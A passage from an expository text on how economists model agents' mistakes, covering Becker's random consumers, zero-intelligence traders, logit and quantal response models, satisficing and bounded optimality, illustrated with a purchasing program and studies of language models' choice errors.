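These steps assume that the analyst has recorded all the important inputs and chosen the right form for the frontier. They also assume that luck is symmetrical, that inefficiency has the shape the analyst specified, and that the two are independent of each other and of the inputs. If bad luck comes as rare but expensive breakdowns, it also creates a long tail on the low side, and the method will count it as inefficiency. An unrecorded input, such as better soil on one farm, can make its neighbours look wasteful. Barclay (1986), in *Efficiency and Frontier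 Production Functions*, raises serious questions about the validity of frontier methods, which he treats as one theory of why firms' results vary.

The choice of method also affects the scores. According to Frantz, the average score in studies of American banks is 0.72 with nonparametric methods, which assume no particular formula for the frontier, and 0.84 with parametric ones. Nonparametric methods usually make no allowance for luck, which may explain some of the difference.

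An agent's own random errors can look like luck. Suppose 50 offices each place 100 orders with version A of the purchasing program. Each office will make about ten errors, and most will spend between 9,070 and 9,130. An analyst who saw only these totals would find a nearly symmetrical spread around 9,100, place the frontier not far below that figure and conclude that the offices were almost perfectly efficient. The analyst would need to see the rejected quotes to learn that every office could have spent 9,000.

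### Acting as if they maximised

Economists have another reason for assuming that agents optimise even when they plainly make mistakes. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiards player makes shots as if they had solved equations for the angles, though they haven't. Similarly, an economist can treat firms as if they maximised profit, as long as the predictions come true. Friedman also argued that firms that fall far short of maximising profit will tend to go out of business, whatever their managers are trying to do.

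The argument from survival depends on the competition. The weaker Egyptian refinery lasted for years beside a neighbour with nearly twice its productivity. A company that overpays for toner is not at a disadvantage if all its competitors use version B.

Success in prediction is also a weaker defence if another theory predicts just as well. One of the main predictions of standard theory is that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, point out that Gary Becker derived the same result in 1962 for consumers who were not rational.

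### Becker's random shoppers

Becker's random consumers spend their whole budget but divide it between two goods by chance. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows why their average purchases of a good still fall when its price rises. Let *I* be the budget, *p* the price of toner and *a* the share of the budget spent on toner, a random number between 0 and 1. A shopper buys *aI/p* cartridges. If the average of *a* is *m*, average purchases are *mI/p*, which falls when *p* rises. Becker assumed that every division of the budget was equally likely, so *m* is ½. Peck shows that average purchases fall under any distribution of *a* whose average is above 0 and below 1. Peck also assumes that prices don't affect the distribution.

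For example, suppose shoppers have 10 to spend, paper costs 2 a box and toner costs 1 a cartridge. On average, they buy 2.5 boxes and 5 cartridges. If the price of toner doubles, average toner purchases fall to 2.5.

This might seem to happen only because the price rise makes the shoppers poorer. But the result survives if we raise their budgets enough to pay for the old average purchases. The old average bundle now costs 15, so we give each shopper 15. They spend an average of 7.5 on toner and buy 3.75 cartridges, still fewer than 5. In general, if the price rises from p to q, average purchases after compensation are

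mI × [(1 − m)/q + m/p],

which is less than mI/p whenever q is greater than p. No shopper has responded to the price. As Sundstrom (2014) explains, the price changes which bundles the shoppers can afford, and that shifts the average.

Becker also considered consumers governed by inertia, whom Peck (2004) describes as trying to buy what they bought before. Someone who used to buy one box of paper and eight cartridges would now need 18, which exceeds the compensated budget of 15, so they have to cut back. Someone who bought four boxes and two cartridges needs only 12 and can keep buying the same amounts. Total toner purchases therefore fall, even though everyone tries to buy what they did before.

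The average purchases of many random shoppers look rational. In this example, they match the choices of one person who maximises the number of boxes multiplied by the number of cartridges. The averages would satisfy GARP and have an Afriat index of 1, although many individual shoppers would make choices that contradict each other. An observer who saw only the averages could infer a utility function that none of the shoppers has.

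Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use Becker's result against the claim that markets are optimal. If random behaviour predicts demand as well as rational behaviour does, then by Friedman's own criterion we have no reason to insist on rationality. But without rationality, we can't conclude that people end up with what is best for them. Suppose each shopper needs one cartridge for every box of paper. At the original prices, a budget of 10 could buy 3.33 usable pairs. Random shoppers' demand curve still slopes down as theory predicts, but they get an average of only 1.67 pairs, half of what they could have had.

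*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the alternative to rational choice, and judges the "as if" defence weak in several senses. Both theories predict that demand falls after a price rise, so observing such a fall cannot distinguish them, but a GARP test with high power can.

Kirzner (1962), in *Rational Action and Economic Theory*, objected that Becker had not removed rationality from the market. As Langlois (2009) summarises the objection in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Becker's consumers take prices as given, so someone else must set them, presumably firms that notice changing conditions and respond rationally. If demand for toner falls and suppliers are left with unsold stock, the price will come down only if one of them decides to lower it. Becker explained why a demand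 curve slopes down, but not how prices reach the level at which buyers want as much as suppliers offer.

### Zero-intelligence traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, went further and made both buyers and sellers act at random. They replaced human traders with programs in a continuous double auction, where buyers can post bids and sellers can post asks at any time. When a bid meets or exceeds an ask, the two trade at the price of whichever came first.

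The programs had no memory and did not learn or try to make a profit. In the unconstrained version, they could bid or ask any price in the permitted range, even at a loss. In the constrained version, a buyer drew each bid at random between zero and the good's value to that buyer, and a seller drew each ask at random between the good's cost and an upper limit. With this constraint, allocative efficiency was close to 100%. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, note that the unconstrained traders did not reach efficient outcomes.

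A small market for toner shows why the constraint helps. Three buyers value a cartridge at 120, 100 and 70, and three suppliers can make one for 60, 80 and 110. Their total gain is largest, at 80, when the two buyers with the highest values trade with the two lowest-cost suppliers.

| Trades (buyer's value and supplier's cost) | Total gain | Allocative efficiency | Possible with the constraint? |
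|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 60, 100 and 80 | 80 | 100% | Yes |
| 120 and 110, 100 and 60 | 50 | 62.5% | Yes |
| 120 and 110, 100 and 80, 70 and 60 | 40 | 50% | Yes |
| 120 and 60, 100 and 80, 70 and 110 | 40 | 50% | No |

The constraint rules out trades that lose money. It doesn't guarantee efficiency, but it makes better outcomes more likely. If a supplier asks for 60, a random bid has a 50% chance of meeting that price when it comes from a buyer who values toner at 120, 40% from the buyer at 100, and only 14% from the buyer at 70. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, and for similar reasons so do the suppliers with the lowest costs.

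Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of its traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. They treated the traders' budget constraint as part of market discipline.

Gjerstad and Shachat dispute that label. A market's organisers can reasonably stop people from bidding more money than they have. But they have no reason to stop someone with 200 from paying 130 for a cartridge they value at 120, and they usually don't know that value. To enforce the rule, they would have to question buyers about their values and confiscate their spare cash. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is a form of individual rationality, because the traders never accept a deal that leaves them worse off. This is much less than maximising, since a constrained buyer might bid 119 when 61 would have been enough, but it means the traders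 are not completely irrational.

Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had proved a related result in 1975. If people make random proposals but never propose a deal that would hurt themselves, and can keep trading, they eventually reach an outcome that no one can improve on without hurting someone else. In the third row of the table, the buyer who values toner at 70 could sell the cartridge to the supplier who would otherwise spend 110 making one, which would recover the missing 40. Gode and Sunder did not allow such resale, so their traders reached high efficiency under a stricter rule.

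### Unstable prices and second chances

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices converged towards the level at which supply equals demand, but Gjerstad and Shachat find that they do not. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. The range of possible prices tends to narrow during a period, because the traders with most to gain leave early, but it widens again when the next period begins. People carry what they have learnt into the next period, which random traders can't do.

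A little learning is enough to steady prices. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a model in which traders use past bids, asks and sales to estimate the chance that others will accept an offer, then choose the offer with the highest expected gain. The median standard deviation of prices fell to 1.74, almost the same as with human traders. The model's traders do optimise, but only against a simple estimate of how others will respond.

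The efficiency result also depends on a rule that Gode and Sunder mentioned only as a simplification. After each trade, the auction cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, and the remaining traders drew new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, called this resampling and tested what happens without it. They ran 500 simulations with 200 constrained traders, each of whom could buy or sell one unit.

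| | With resampling | Without resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean allocative efficiency | 0.910 | 0.497 |
| Lowest in 500 runs | 0.759 | 0.246 |
| Highest in 500 runs | 0.978 | 0.684 |

Without resampling, each trader gets only one random quote. A buyer who values toner at 120 but happens to bid 15 keeps that bid for the rest of the session. With resampling, the buyer can draw again after each trade, and a second draw can correct a random error, similar to running version A several times on the same order. LiCalzi and colleagues found that partial resampling can achieve similar efficiency, so the auction does not have to cancel every quote after every trade.

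*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* concludes that avoiding losses is not enough to make a market efficient, so the market's rules matter. It also reports that learning greatly improves efficiency without resampling, when traders get no second chance, but slightly reduces it with resampling.

These criticisms weaken Gode and Sunder's claim that traders' behaviour hardly matters, but they support the broader idea that good rules can compensate for poor choices. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) takes a more limited position than the original paper, that only some market outcomes are sensitive to how intelligent the traders are. In these simulations, under the right rules, traders' intelligence has little effect on who ends up with the goods, but it does affect the path of prices.

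### What efficiency reveals about the agents

An efficient outcome is weak evidence that the people or programs behind it optimise. If expert traders and constrained random traders both achieve an efficiency close to 100%, that figure gives us little reason to think a market contains one kind rather than the other. Prices are more informative, because they vary about five times as much among the random traders. But even steady prices don't show that traders fully optimise, since traders with a simple learning rule produce them too.

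An inefficient outcome is also not good evidence that individuals fail to optimise. The print shop's staff may be choosing the pace that suits them best under their contracts, even though the shop produces 80 boxes instead of 100 and a better contract would benefit everyone.

The company can make its purchasing efficient without improving the program. If it blocks every order above the lowest quote and has the program try again, its cost efficiency will be 1. The company can enforce this rule because it sees both quotes, whereas the organisers of a market don't know what a good is worth to each buyer. Version A would still choose the wrong supplier one time in ten, but an auditor would find these errors only in the blocked orders, not in the accounts. The company would start overpaying again if it moved the program to an office without the rule.

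## What follows if mistakes are modelled as random noise?

Version A of the purchasing program picks the more expensive supplier in one order out of ten, and so far the two quotes have always been 10 apart. The company may want to know how often the program will err when the quotes are 5 or 50 apart, but it can't work that out from the record without an assumption about where the errors come from. Economists have mainly used two such assumptions.

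### Slips and misjudgements

The game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced one such model, the trembling hand, in 1975. A player chooses the best action but may slip and take another, and the chance of a slip doesn't depend on how much the player would lose by it. Selten wanted to weed out implausible equilibria. (An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.) *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the idea as a requirement that a reasonable equilibrium survive occasional mistakes by opponents. For example, a player loses nothing by making a ruinous threat that nobody will ever test, but the threat looks less attractive if an opponent might test it by accident. Selten let the trembles shrink towards zero, so they were a tool for judging equilibria and not a description of real mistakes. Economists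 later used trembles of a fixed size to fit people's choices in experiments.

The other assumption comes from psychology. People who have to say which of two lights is brighter rarely get it wrong when the difference is large, but they come close to guessing when it is small. In the economic version, an agent perceives each option's value plus a random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and all follow the same bell-like curve, known as the extreme-value distribution, the chance of choosing option j is

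P(j) = exp(λuⱼ) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂) + …].

Here uⱼ is the value of option j and λ is the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when λ is large it almost always picks the best option. This model is called logit choice. Economists can also derive it from the cost of paying attention. AI researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational and often assume this model when they infer goals from behaviour.

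With two quotes, the odds of choosing the cheaper one are exp(λ × price gap), where λ is the precision. Version A's odds are 9 to 1 at a gap of 10, so its precision is (ln 9) / 10, or about 0.22 per unit of cost. Each additional 10 in the gap multiplies the odds by nine. The table compares this with a tremble that also gives a 10% error rate at a gap of 10.

| Price gap | Error rate with trembles | Average loss per order | Error rate with logit choice | Average loss per order |
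|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 44.5% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.00 | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| 50 | 10% | 5.00 | 0.002% | 0.001 |

The difference affects which orders the company should check. If the program trembles, the average loss grows with the gap, so the company should check the orders with the largest gaps. Under logit choice, the average loss never exceeds about 1.27 per order, and orders with large gaps need little checking because the program rarely gets them wrong.

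Real shopping agents seem to make some mistakes that depend on the stakes and some that don't. In Allouah and colleagues' web shop, Claude Sonnet 3.5's rate of missing the cheapest of eight listings fell from 63.7% to 32.5% as the discount rose from 1% to 10%. A fixed tremble can't explain the fall. But logit choice fitted to the first figure predicts fewer than one miss in 100,000 trials at the larger discount. The fitted formula also predicts practically no misses for GPT-4.1, which had a miss rate of 1.2%.

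Logit choice also assumes that only the difference between two values matters. If the quotes were 900 and 1,000, the program would err about once in 3.5 billion orders at a precision of 0.22. Goeree and colleagues doubt that errors work this way, since a mistake of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They discuss an older rule, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the values. If we apply that rule to the quotes, the program would still err once in ten orders at 900 and 1,000.

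### Imprecise, or not very interested?

A precision of 0.22 reflects both the program's competence and how much importance it gives to cost. Let w be the importance it attaches to each unit of cost. The odds of a correct choice are then exp(λ × w × gap), and we can infer only the product λw from the orders. If that product is 0.22, Version A could have a precision of 2.2 and an importance of 0.1, which would mean that it compares quotes accurately but gives little weight to cost. It could also have a precision of 0.022 and an importance of 10, which would mean that it gives cost a lot of weight but compares quotes poorly.

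Observing more orders would not help the company tell the two buyers apart, because both have the same error rate at every price gap. The company would need other evidence, such as how the program compares prices. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) uses a much more flexible model but has the same limit, so it has to fix the scale of utility before it can measure the spread of the errors.

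The fitted precision also depends on the units. If the company kept its accounts in cents, version A's precision would be 0.0022. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives this as one reason not to compare fitted precisions between games with different payoff scales. A second reason is specific to language models, which draw each word at random from weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, so raising it may lower the fitted precision without changing what the model prefers.

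Version B has the same overall error rate as version A, so an analyst who pools its 100 orders will also estimate a precision of 0.22. But this estimate describes version B badly. The price gap is 10 on every order, so logit choice implies a 10% error rate for both paper and toner, whereas version B's errors are all on toner. If ten errors fell at random among the 100 orders, the chance that they would fall on exactly the ten toner orders would be about 1 in 17 trillion. Estimating a separate precision for toner doesn't help much. Even at λ = 0, the program would choose the more expensive toner only half the time, so the chance of ten such choices in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

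### When everyone expects mistakes

In a game, one player's errors change what is best for the others. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium to account for this. Each player chooses noisily, favouring actions with higher expected payoffs, and correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action. The probabilities used to calculate expected payoffs must therefore match those produced by the players' noisy choices.

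Suppose one of the company's suppliers pads either the toner invoice or the paper invoice each month, and the company's auditor has time to check only one. Each cell below lists the auditor's payoff first.

| | Supplier pads toner | Supplier pads paper |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks toner | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Auditor checks paper | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

These payoffs come from a lopsided form of matching pennies in Goeree and colleagues. The auditor wants to match the supplier's choice and the supplier wants to avoid a match, but the auditor gains much more from catching padded toner than from catching padded paper. The auditor checks toner with probability q, and the supplier pads it with probability p. On average, the auditor gains 12p − 2 by checking toner instead of paper, and the supplier gains 2 − 4q by padding toner instead of paper.

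In a standard Nash equilibrium, where players make no errors, both players must be indifferent between their options, or they would stop mixing. So p = 1/6 and q = 1/2. If the prize for catching padded toner were 1, both probabilities would be 1/2. Raising the prize to 9 changes only the supplier's behaviour, because the auditor's probability, q, depends only on the supplier's payoffs.

With logit choice and the same precision for both players, the two conditions are

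q = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(12p − 2))] and p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(2 − 4q))].

At λ = 1 they hold together when q is about 0.76 and p about 0.26.

| Precision λ | Auditor checks toner | Supplier pads toner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 37% |
| 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 2 | 68% | 20% |
| 10 | 54% | 17% |
| No errors (Nash) | 50% | 16.7% |

The auditor now favours checking toner, which offers the larger prize. The supplier responds by padding toner less often, but not consistently enough to remove the advantage of checking it, so the auditor continues to favour it.

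People lean the same way in experiments. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, describes a similar game that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran in 2001, in which the largest prize was eight times the smallest. Nash equilibrium predicts that the player who can win the largest prize will try for it half the time, but 96% of people in that role did. Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of this deviation but not its size. With one precision for both players and no risk aversion, the logit version can't raise the share above about 85% in this game.

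Foster gave the game to six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. With reasoning switched on, they chose the action with the large prize in 95% to 99.7% of trials, much like people. Two other results fit noise poorly. When the payoffs were symmetrical, the models almost always took whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so each model in the same role chose each action about half the time. As with version B, a fixed rule looked like chance in the totals. Foster also multiplied all the prizes by ten, which under logit choice has the same effect as multiplying the precision by ten. In the auditor's game, raising λ from 1 to 10 would cut the share of toner checks from 76% to 54%. No model's average share moved by more than 4.4 percentage points, although the prizes were hypothetical.

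### Errors that fit anything

When a single precision fits badly, some researchers have loosened the model by giving each player a separate precision, and others by adding risk aversion. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how far the model can be loosened before it fits everything. Logit choice assumes that errors are independent across actions and that they all have the same distribution. They proved that if we drop either assumption and keep the other, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game with finitely many players and actions, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must average zero.

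To see how the proof works, suppose the purchasing program buys at 100 instead of 90 in nine orders out of ten, and we want to describe it as a cost minimiser with unbiased errors.

If the errors on the two quotes can have different distributions, the program may usually choose the more expensive quote even though the errors average zero. For example, it might always read the cheaper quote correctly, but read the other quote, which is 100, as 80 with probability 0.9 and as 280 with probability 0.1. It would then take the quote of 100 nine times in ten.

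If the errors must have the same distribution but may depend on each other, we can generate them with a wheel marked from −100 to 100. A spin picks the amount by which the program underestimates the cheaper quote, and the point 20 steps further round gives the amount for the dearer quote. Each error is equally likely to fall anywhere on the wheel, so the two have the same distribution and average zero. The program underestimates the dearer quote by 20 more than the cheaper one, making it look 10 cheaper, except when the 20 steps cross the join between 100 and −100, which happens one time in ten.

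Equilibrium requires every player's choices to fit everyone else's, but this doesn't restrict the errors further. Once we have observed how often each player chooses each action, every expected payoff is a fixed number. Each player then faces a choice like the program's, so we can design each player's errors separately to match the observed frequencies.

The result resembles the argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, except that here we keep the payoffs fixed and invent errors, rather than a utility function, to fit the behaviour. So under these loose assumptions, an observer who didn't know the payoffs could learn nothing about them from behaviour in a single game.

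Haile and colleagues say that this is not a critique of the equilibrium concept, and the usual logit version can rule out a great deal. In a game with three actions, a player's behaviour is described by two independent probabilities, and logit choice restricts them to a set of curves. How much this excludes depends on the game, so they suggest simulating the range of possible outcomes before treating a good fit as a success.

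### Better options more often

Goeree and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this theorem. They argue that an agent who usually picks the worst option is not a noisy version of a rational one, so we should exclude such behaviour from the start. Their regular quantal response equilibrium leaves out the hidden errors and puts four conditions on the choice probabilities:

1. Every action has some chance of being chosen.
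2. The probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
3. If the payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
4. A player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower payoff.

In the auditor's game, the fourth condition alone excludes five-sixths of the possible combinations of p and q. If the supplier pads toner more than one time in six, the auditor does better by checking toner and so must check it more than half the time. The supplier must then pad toner less than half the time. So q, the probability that the auditor checks toner, lies between 1/2 and 1, and p, the probability that the supplier pads it, lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The third condition implies that the auditor checks toner more often as the prize rises, which agrees with the experiments and contradicts Nash equilibrium.

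A single game can't refute the model if the observed point lies within that region. A logit model with a separate precision for each player can reach every point inside it, because it has two free parameters to match two observed numbers. A second version of the game, in which catching padded toner pays 0 instead of 9, gives a stronger test. In that version, q must be at most 1/2 and p must lie between 1/2 and 2/3. The two regions share only the point where both players choose each action with probability 1/2, even if the errors differ between the versions.

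The fourth condition follows if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker requirement than independent and identically distributed errors, but it can fail for ordinary reasons. In an example adapted from Goeree and colleagues, three suppliers quote 80, 90 and 100. The program reads the first two quotes almost perfectly, but the third arrives as a blurry scan, which it misreads with a standard deviation of 30. The program will then choose the worst quote, 100, about a quarter of the time and the middle one, 90, almost never, even though its errors are unbiased. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this, but documents in different formats could easily cause it in software.

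### Holding the errors still

We can require the distribution of the random errors to stay the same when payoffs change, instead of restricting its shape. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) uses this assumption, which economists call invariance, as the basis for a test. With two options, if the program chooses wrongly in 10% of orders at a payoff gap of 10, it can't do so in 20% at a gap of 20, whatever the shape of the distribution.

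With more options, the test compares games in a cycle that ends where it began. At each step from game m to the next, we take the change in each action's expected payoff u and multiply it by the probability π with which the player chose that action in game m. The total over all actions j and all steps must not be positive:

Σₘ Σⱼ (uⱼᵐ⁺¹ − uⱼᵐ) πⱼᵐ ≤ 0.

For a cycle of two games, this says that choices must shift, on balance, towards the actions whose payoffs rose.

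Melo and colleagues tested the model on 96 students, who played four card-matching games in which each player had three actions. The games differed only in the payoffs of one player, called Row. For the pooled data, the test statistic was 68.2 against a 5% rejection threshold of 30.0, so the data clearly rejected the model. Every significant violation came from Row's choices. When the students were tested individually, only 29 failed at the 5% level. This suggests that people make different kinds of errors, which the pooled test doesn't allow for. But each student played each game only 10 or 20 times, so a pass is weak evidence for the model. The individual tests also check only whether a student responded sensibly to other players, not whether the whole group was in equilibrium. A failure could come from a changing error distribution or from more than one equilibrium in the data, though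 the pooled result held when Melo and colleagues allowed for risk aversion.

Hoelzemann and colleagues collected more data per person and let each player's utility function take almost any increasing form. Their 100 participants played 200 rounds of matching pennies with varying payoffs. Under the assumptions of logit errors and utility proportional to money, the test rejected the model of noisy but sensible responses for 70% of participants. With both assumptions relaxed, it rejected the model for 30%. The test still rejected the model on the pooled data, but the model achieved more than 90% of a purely descriptive model's improvement over random guessing.

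Small and very large estimated errors were more common than logit choice implies, and moderate ones were rarer. The errors also didn't average zero. Participants overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6% of the largest reward. The usual model would have treated this consistent bias as noise.

An analyst can also mistake errors in beliefs for errors in choice. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) repeatedly asked people what they expected their opponents to do in the same game. Most people's answers varied even though they had learnt nothing in between. Quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, assumes that expectations are correct. Friedman and Ward found that noise in beliefs and noise in choices both mattered, and that people still violated the models' assumptions in systematic ways.

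### When noise is a hypothesis

A noise term is a hypothesis if it could be wrong about choices we haven't used to fit it. The table shows what different assumptions predict for version A at a gap of 20, given its 10% error rate at a gap of 10. It also shows whether each assumption can account for version B as a cost minimiser that makes errors.

| Assumption about the errors | Version A's error rate at a gap of 20 | Version B |
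|---|---|---|
| They average zero, but may differ for each product and price | Anything above 0% and below 100% | Fits as closely as we like |
| They are interchangeable | Below 50% | Rejected |
| They are the same for every order | At most 10% | Rejected |
| They are logit errors with one precision | 1.2% | Rejected |
| They are trembles of a fixed size | 10% | Rejected |

An analyst can return to the first row without noticing. Haile and colleagues point out that many studies estimate a new precision for each version of a game. If the company estimated a new precision for version A and found a 10% error rate at a gap of 20, it would report that the precision had fallen from 0.22 to 0.11, when it should have concluded that the logit model was wrong and that trembles fitted better.

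Making a model more flexible automatically improves its fit, so a closer fit is not always progress. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) compares a new model with the logit version on twelve games that people played in earlier experiments. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, logit scores 0.0093. The new model scores 0.0072 in its simplest form, 0.0057 with a separate setting for each player and 0.0040 in its most flexible form. Each form includes the one before it as a special case, so the last two gains are partly guaranteed. Accurate predictions for new games would be better evidence of progress.

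Even a model that makes predictions should be compared with a simple baseline. Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied language models in a bluffing game and tried to predict choices they had not used for fitting. Each language model's usual rate of bluffing alone predicted these choices at least as well as every version of quantal response equilibrium they tried. They therefore treat a fitted precision as a summary of behaviour, not a measure of rationality.

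For version B, the company could ask for toner quotes that differ by 50. If the program were a logit chooser with a precision of 0.22, it would almost certainly buy the cheaper toner. If it kept buying the more expensive toner, an analyst could still keep the noise model by assuming a separate error distribution for toner at this price gap. That would fit the orders, but it would not predict what the program would buy at another price gap.

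## Can a mistake be the best choice for an agent with limited time and attention?

Noise models describe how an agent's errors vary with the stakes, but they don't explain why the agent doesn't take more care. Perhaps the extra care isn't worth the effort. If comparing two quotes properly takes time that the purchasing program could spend on other orders, picking the more expensive supplier one time in ten could be part of its best available policy. Researchers who accept this idea still disagree about whether such an agent is optimising.

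### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon thought it usually wasn't. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the calculations of standard theory, which require them to work out the consequences of every option and rank them all. He suggested that people look for an option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise the rule in three steps:

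1. Set an aspiration level, the least that counts as good enough.
2. Search until an option meets that level, and take it.
3. If none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and continue the search.

The level an agent accepts as good enough can also rise when good options are easy to find. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10^24 ways. In the two positions he tried, a player who looked for a good move rather than the best one had to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences.

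Artinger and colleagues report evidence that people choose the first option they find good enough. In a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers, and could change their provisional choice at any time. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above a certain value. Used-car dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells, and these intervals are shorter where dealers have more competitors.

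A stopping rule of this kind can also be the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose a buyer gets quotes one at a time, paying 1.25 for each, and every quote is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. If the buyer already has a quote of 90, the next has a 1 in 4 chance of being lower, and would then be lower by 5 on average. The expected saving is 1.25, which equals the cost of the quote, so the best policy is to accept the first quote of 90 or less. George Stigler analysed search in this way in 1961, and Simon had already derived the optimal acceptance price for someone selling a house.

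Simon nevertheless denied that satisficing was optimisation with a search cost added. To calculate the level of 90, the buyer must know what a quote costs and how likely each price is. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon objected that people would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complex for them. A satisficer might aim for 90 because that was last year's price, and adjust the target if no supplier offered it. Simon accepted that such adjustments might eventually lead to the optimal level, but the satisficer never has to calculate it.

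The two accounts predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If the cost of a quote rises to 5, an optimiser will immediately accept anything up to 100. A satisficer will hold out for 90 until the search has gone badly for a while, and will spend too much on quotes in the meantime.

### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing describes how an agent might choose, but a designer also needs to know which of many possible rules to build. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), bring optimisation back at this point, but apply it to programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

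the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest value V(l, M, E).

Here E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with its probability. The value comes from a utility function that the designer specifies, whether or not the program contains that function.

Bounded optimality takes account of time. A chess program that eventually finds the perfect move is useless if it takes 10^50 times too long. But of all the programs that fit in a given machine, at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, so the machine can always meet this standard.

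Russell and Subramanian prove that if each second of running time reduces value by a fixed amount, the best program runs whichever single procedure has the highest quality after subtracting that loss. Suppose the company can choose between three procedures for its orders. The table shows how much each saves per order on average, compared with always paying the higher quote.

| Procedure | Running time | Saving | Net saving if a second costs 1 | Net saving if a second costs 0.25 |
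|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take either quote without looking | 0 seconds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compare quickly, with 10% errors | 1 second | 9 | 8 | 8.75 |
| Compare carefully, with no errors | 3 seconds | 10 | 7 | 9.25 |

If a second costs 1, the quick comparison is bounded-optimal, although it picks the wrong supplier one time in ten. Each wrong order still loses the company 10, and the company would have preferred the other quote. But any available program that avoided those losses would cost more in running time than it saved. If a second costs only 0.25, the same errors are a reason to replace the program.

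### A bias as a good use of limited thought

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to the human mind. A researcher describes the problem that a mental process solves, the mental operations available, and how much time and mental effort each one takes. The researcher then derives the best way to use those operations, compares the predictions with people's behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

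One bias they explain this way is probability matching. Suppose one of two options wins 70% of the time and the other wins the rest. People often choose the first about 70% of the time, which makes them right in 58% of cases. If they always chose it, they would be right in 70%.

Vul and co-authors propose that people decide by imagining outcomes, each about as often as their experience suggests it occurs, and picking the option that wins most often. Someone who imagines only one outcome will match probabilities, choosing each option as often as it tends to win. Imagining three outcomes takes three times as long but raises accuracy only from 58% to 61%. Vul and co-authors calculated that imagining one outcome gives the highest reward per unit of time if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining the outcome.

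This account implies that people should think more when the stakes are higher. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people gradually moved from matching towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake increased. That is good evidence against a fixed flaw in how people handle probabilities. It is weaker evidence for the calculation itself, because matching is optimal only if people have to choose by simulation, and someone who remembered which option usually won could choose it every time without simulating anything.

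### Paying for information

Economists more often model the cost of information than the cost of particular mental operations. In the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced, an agent decides how much to find out, and about what, before it acts. The theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …) for possibilities with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on. If two suppliers are equally likely to be the cheaper one, entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Once the agent knows which is cheaper, entropy is zero. The amount of information the agent gains is the average reduction in entropy.

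In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay assume that every unit of information costs the same. They prove that if the agent can't tell the options apart beforehand, its best policy is logit choice, with a precision of 1 divided by the cost of a unit of information. This justifies the logit model without assuming that errors follow an extreme-value distribution, an assumption for which they see no clear economic or psychological reason.

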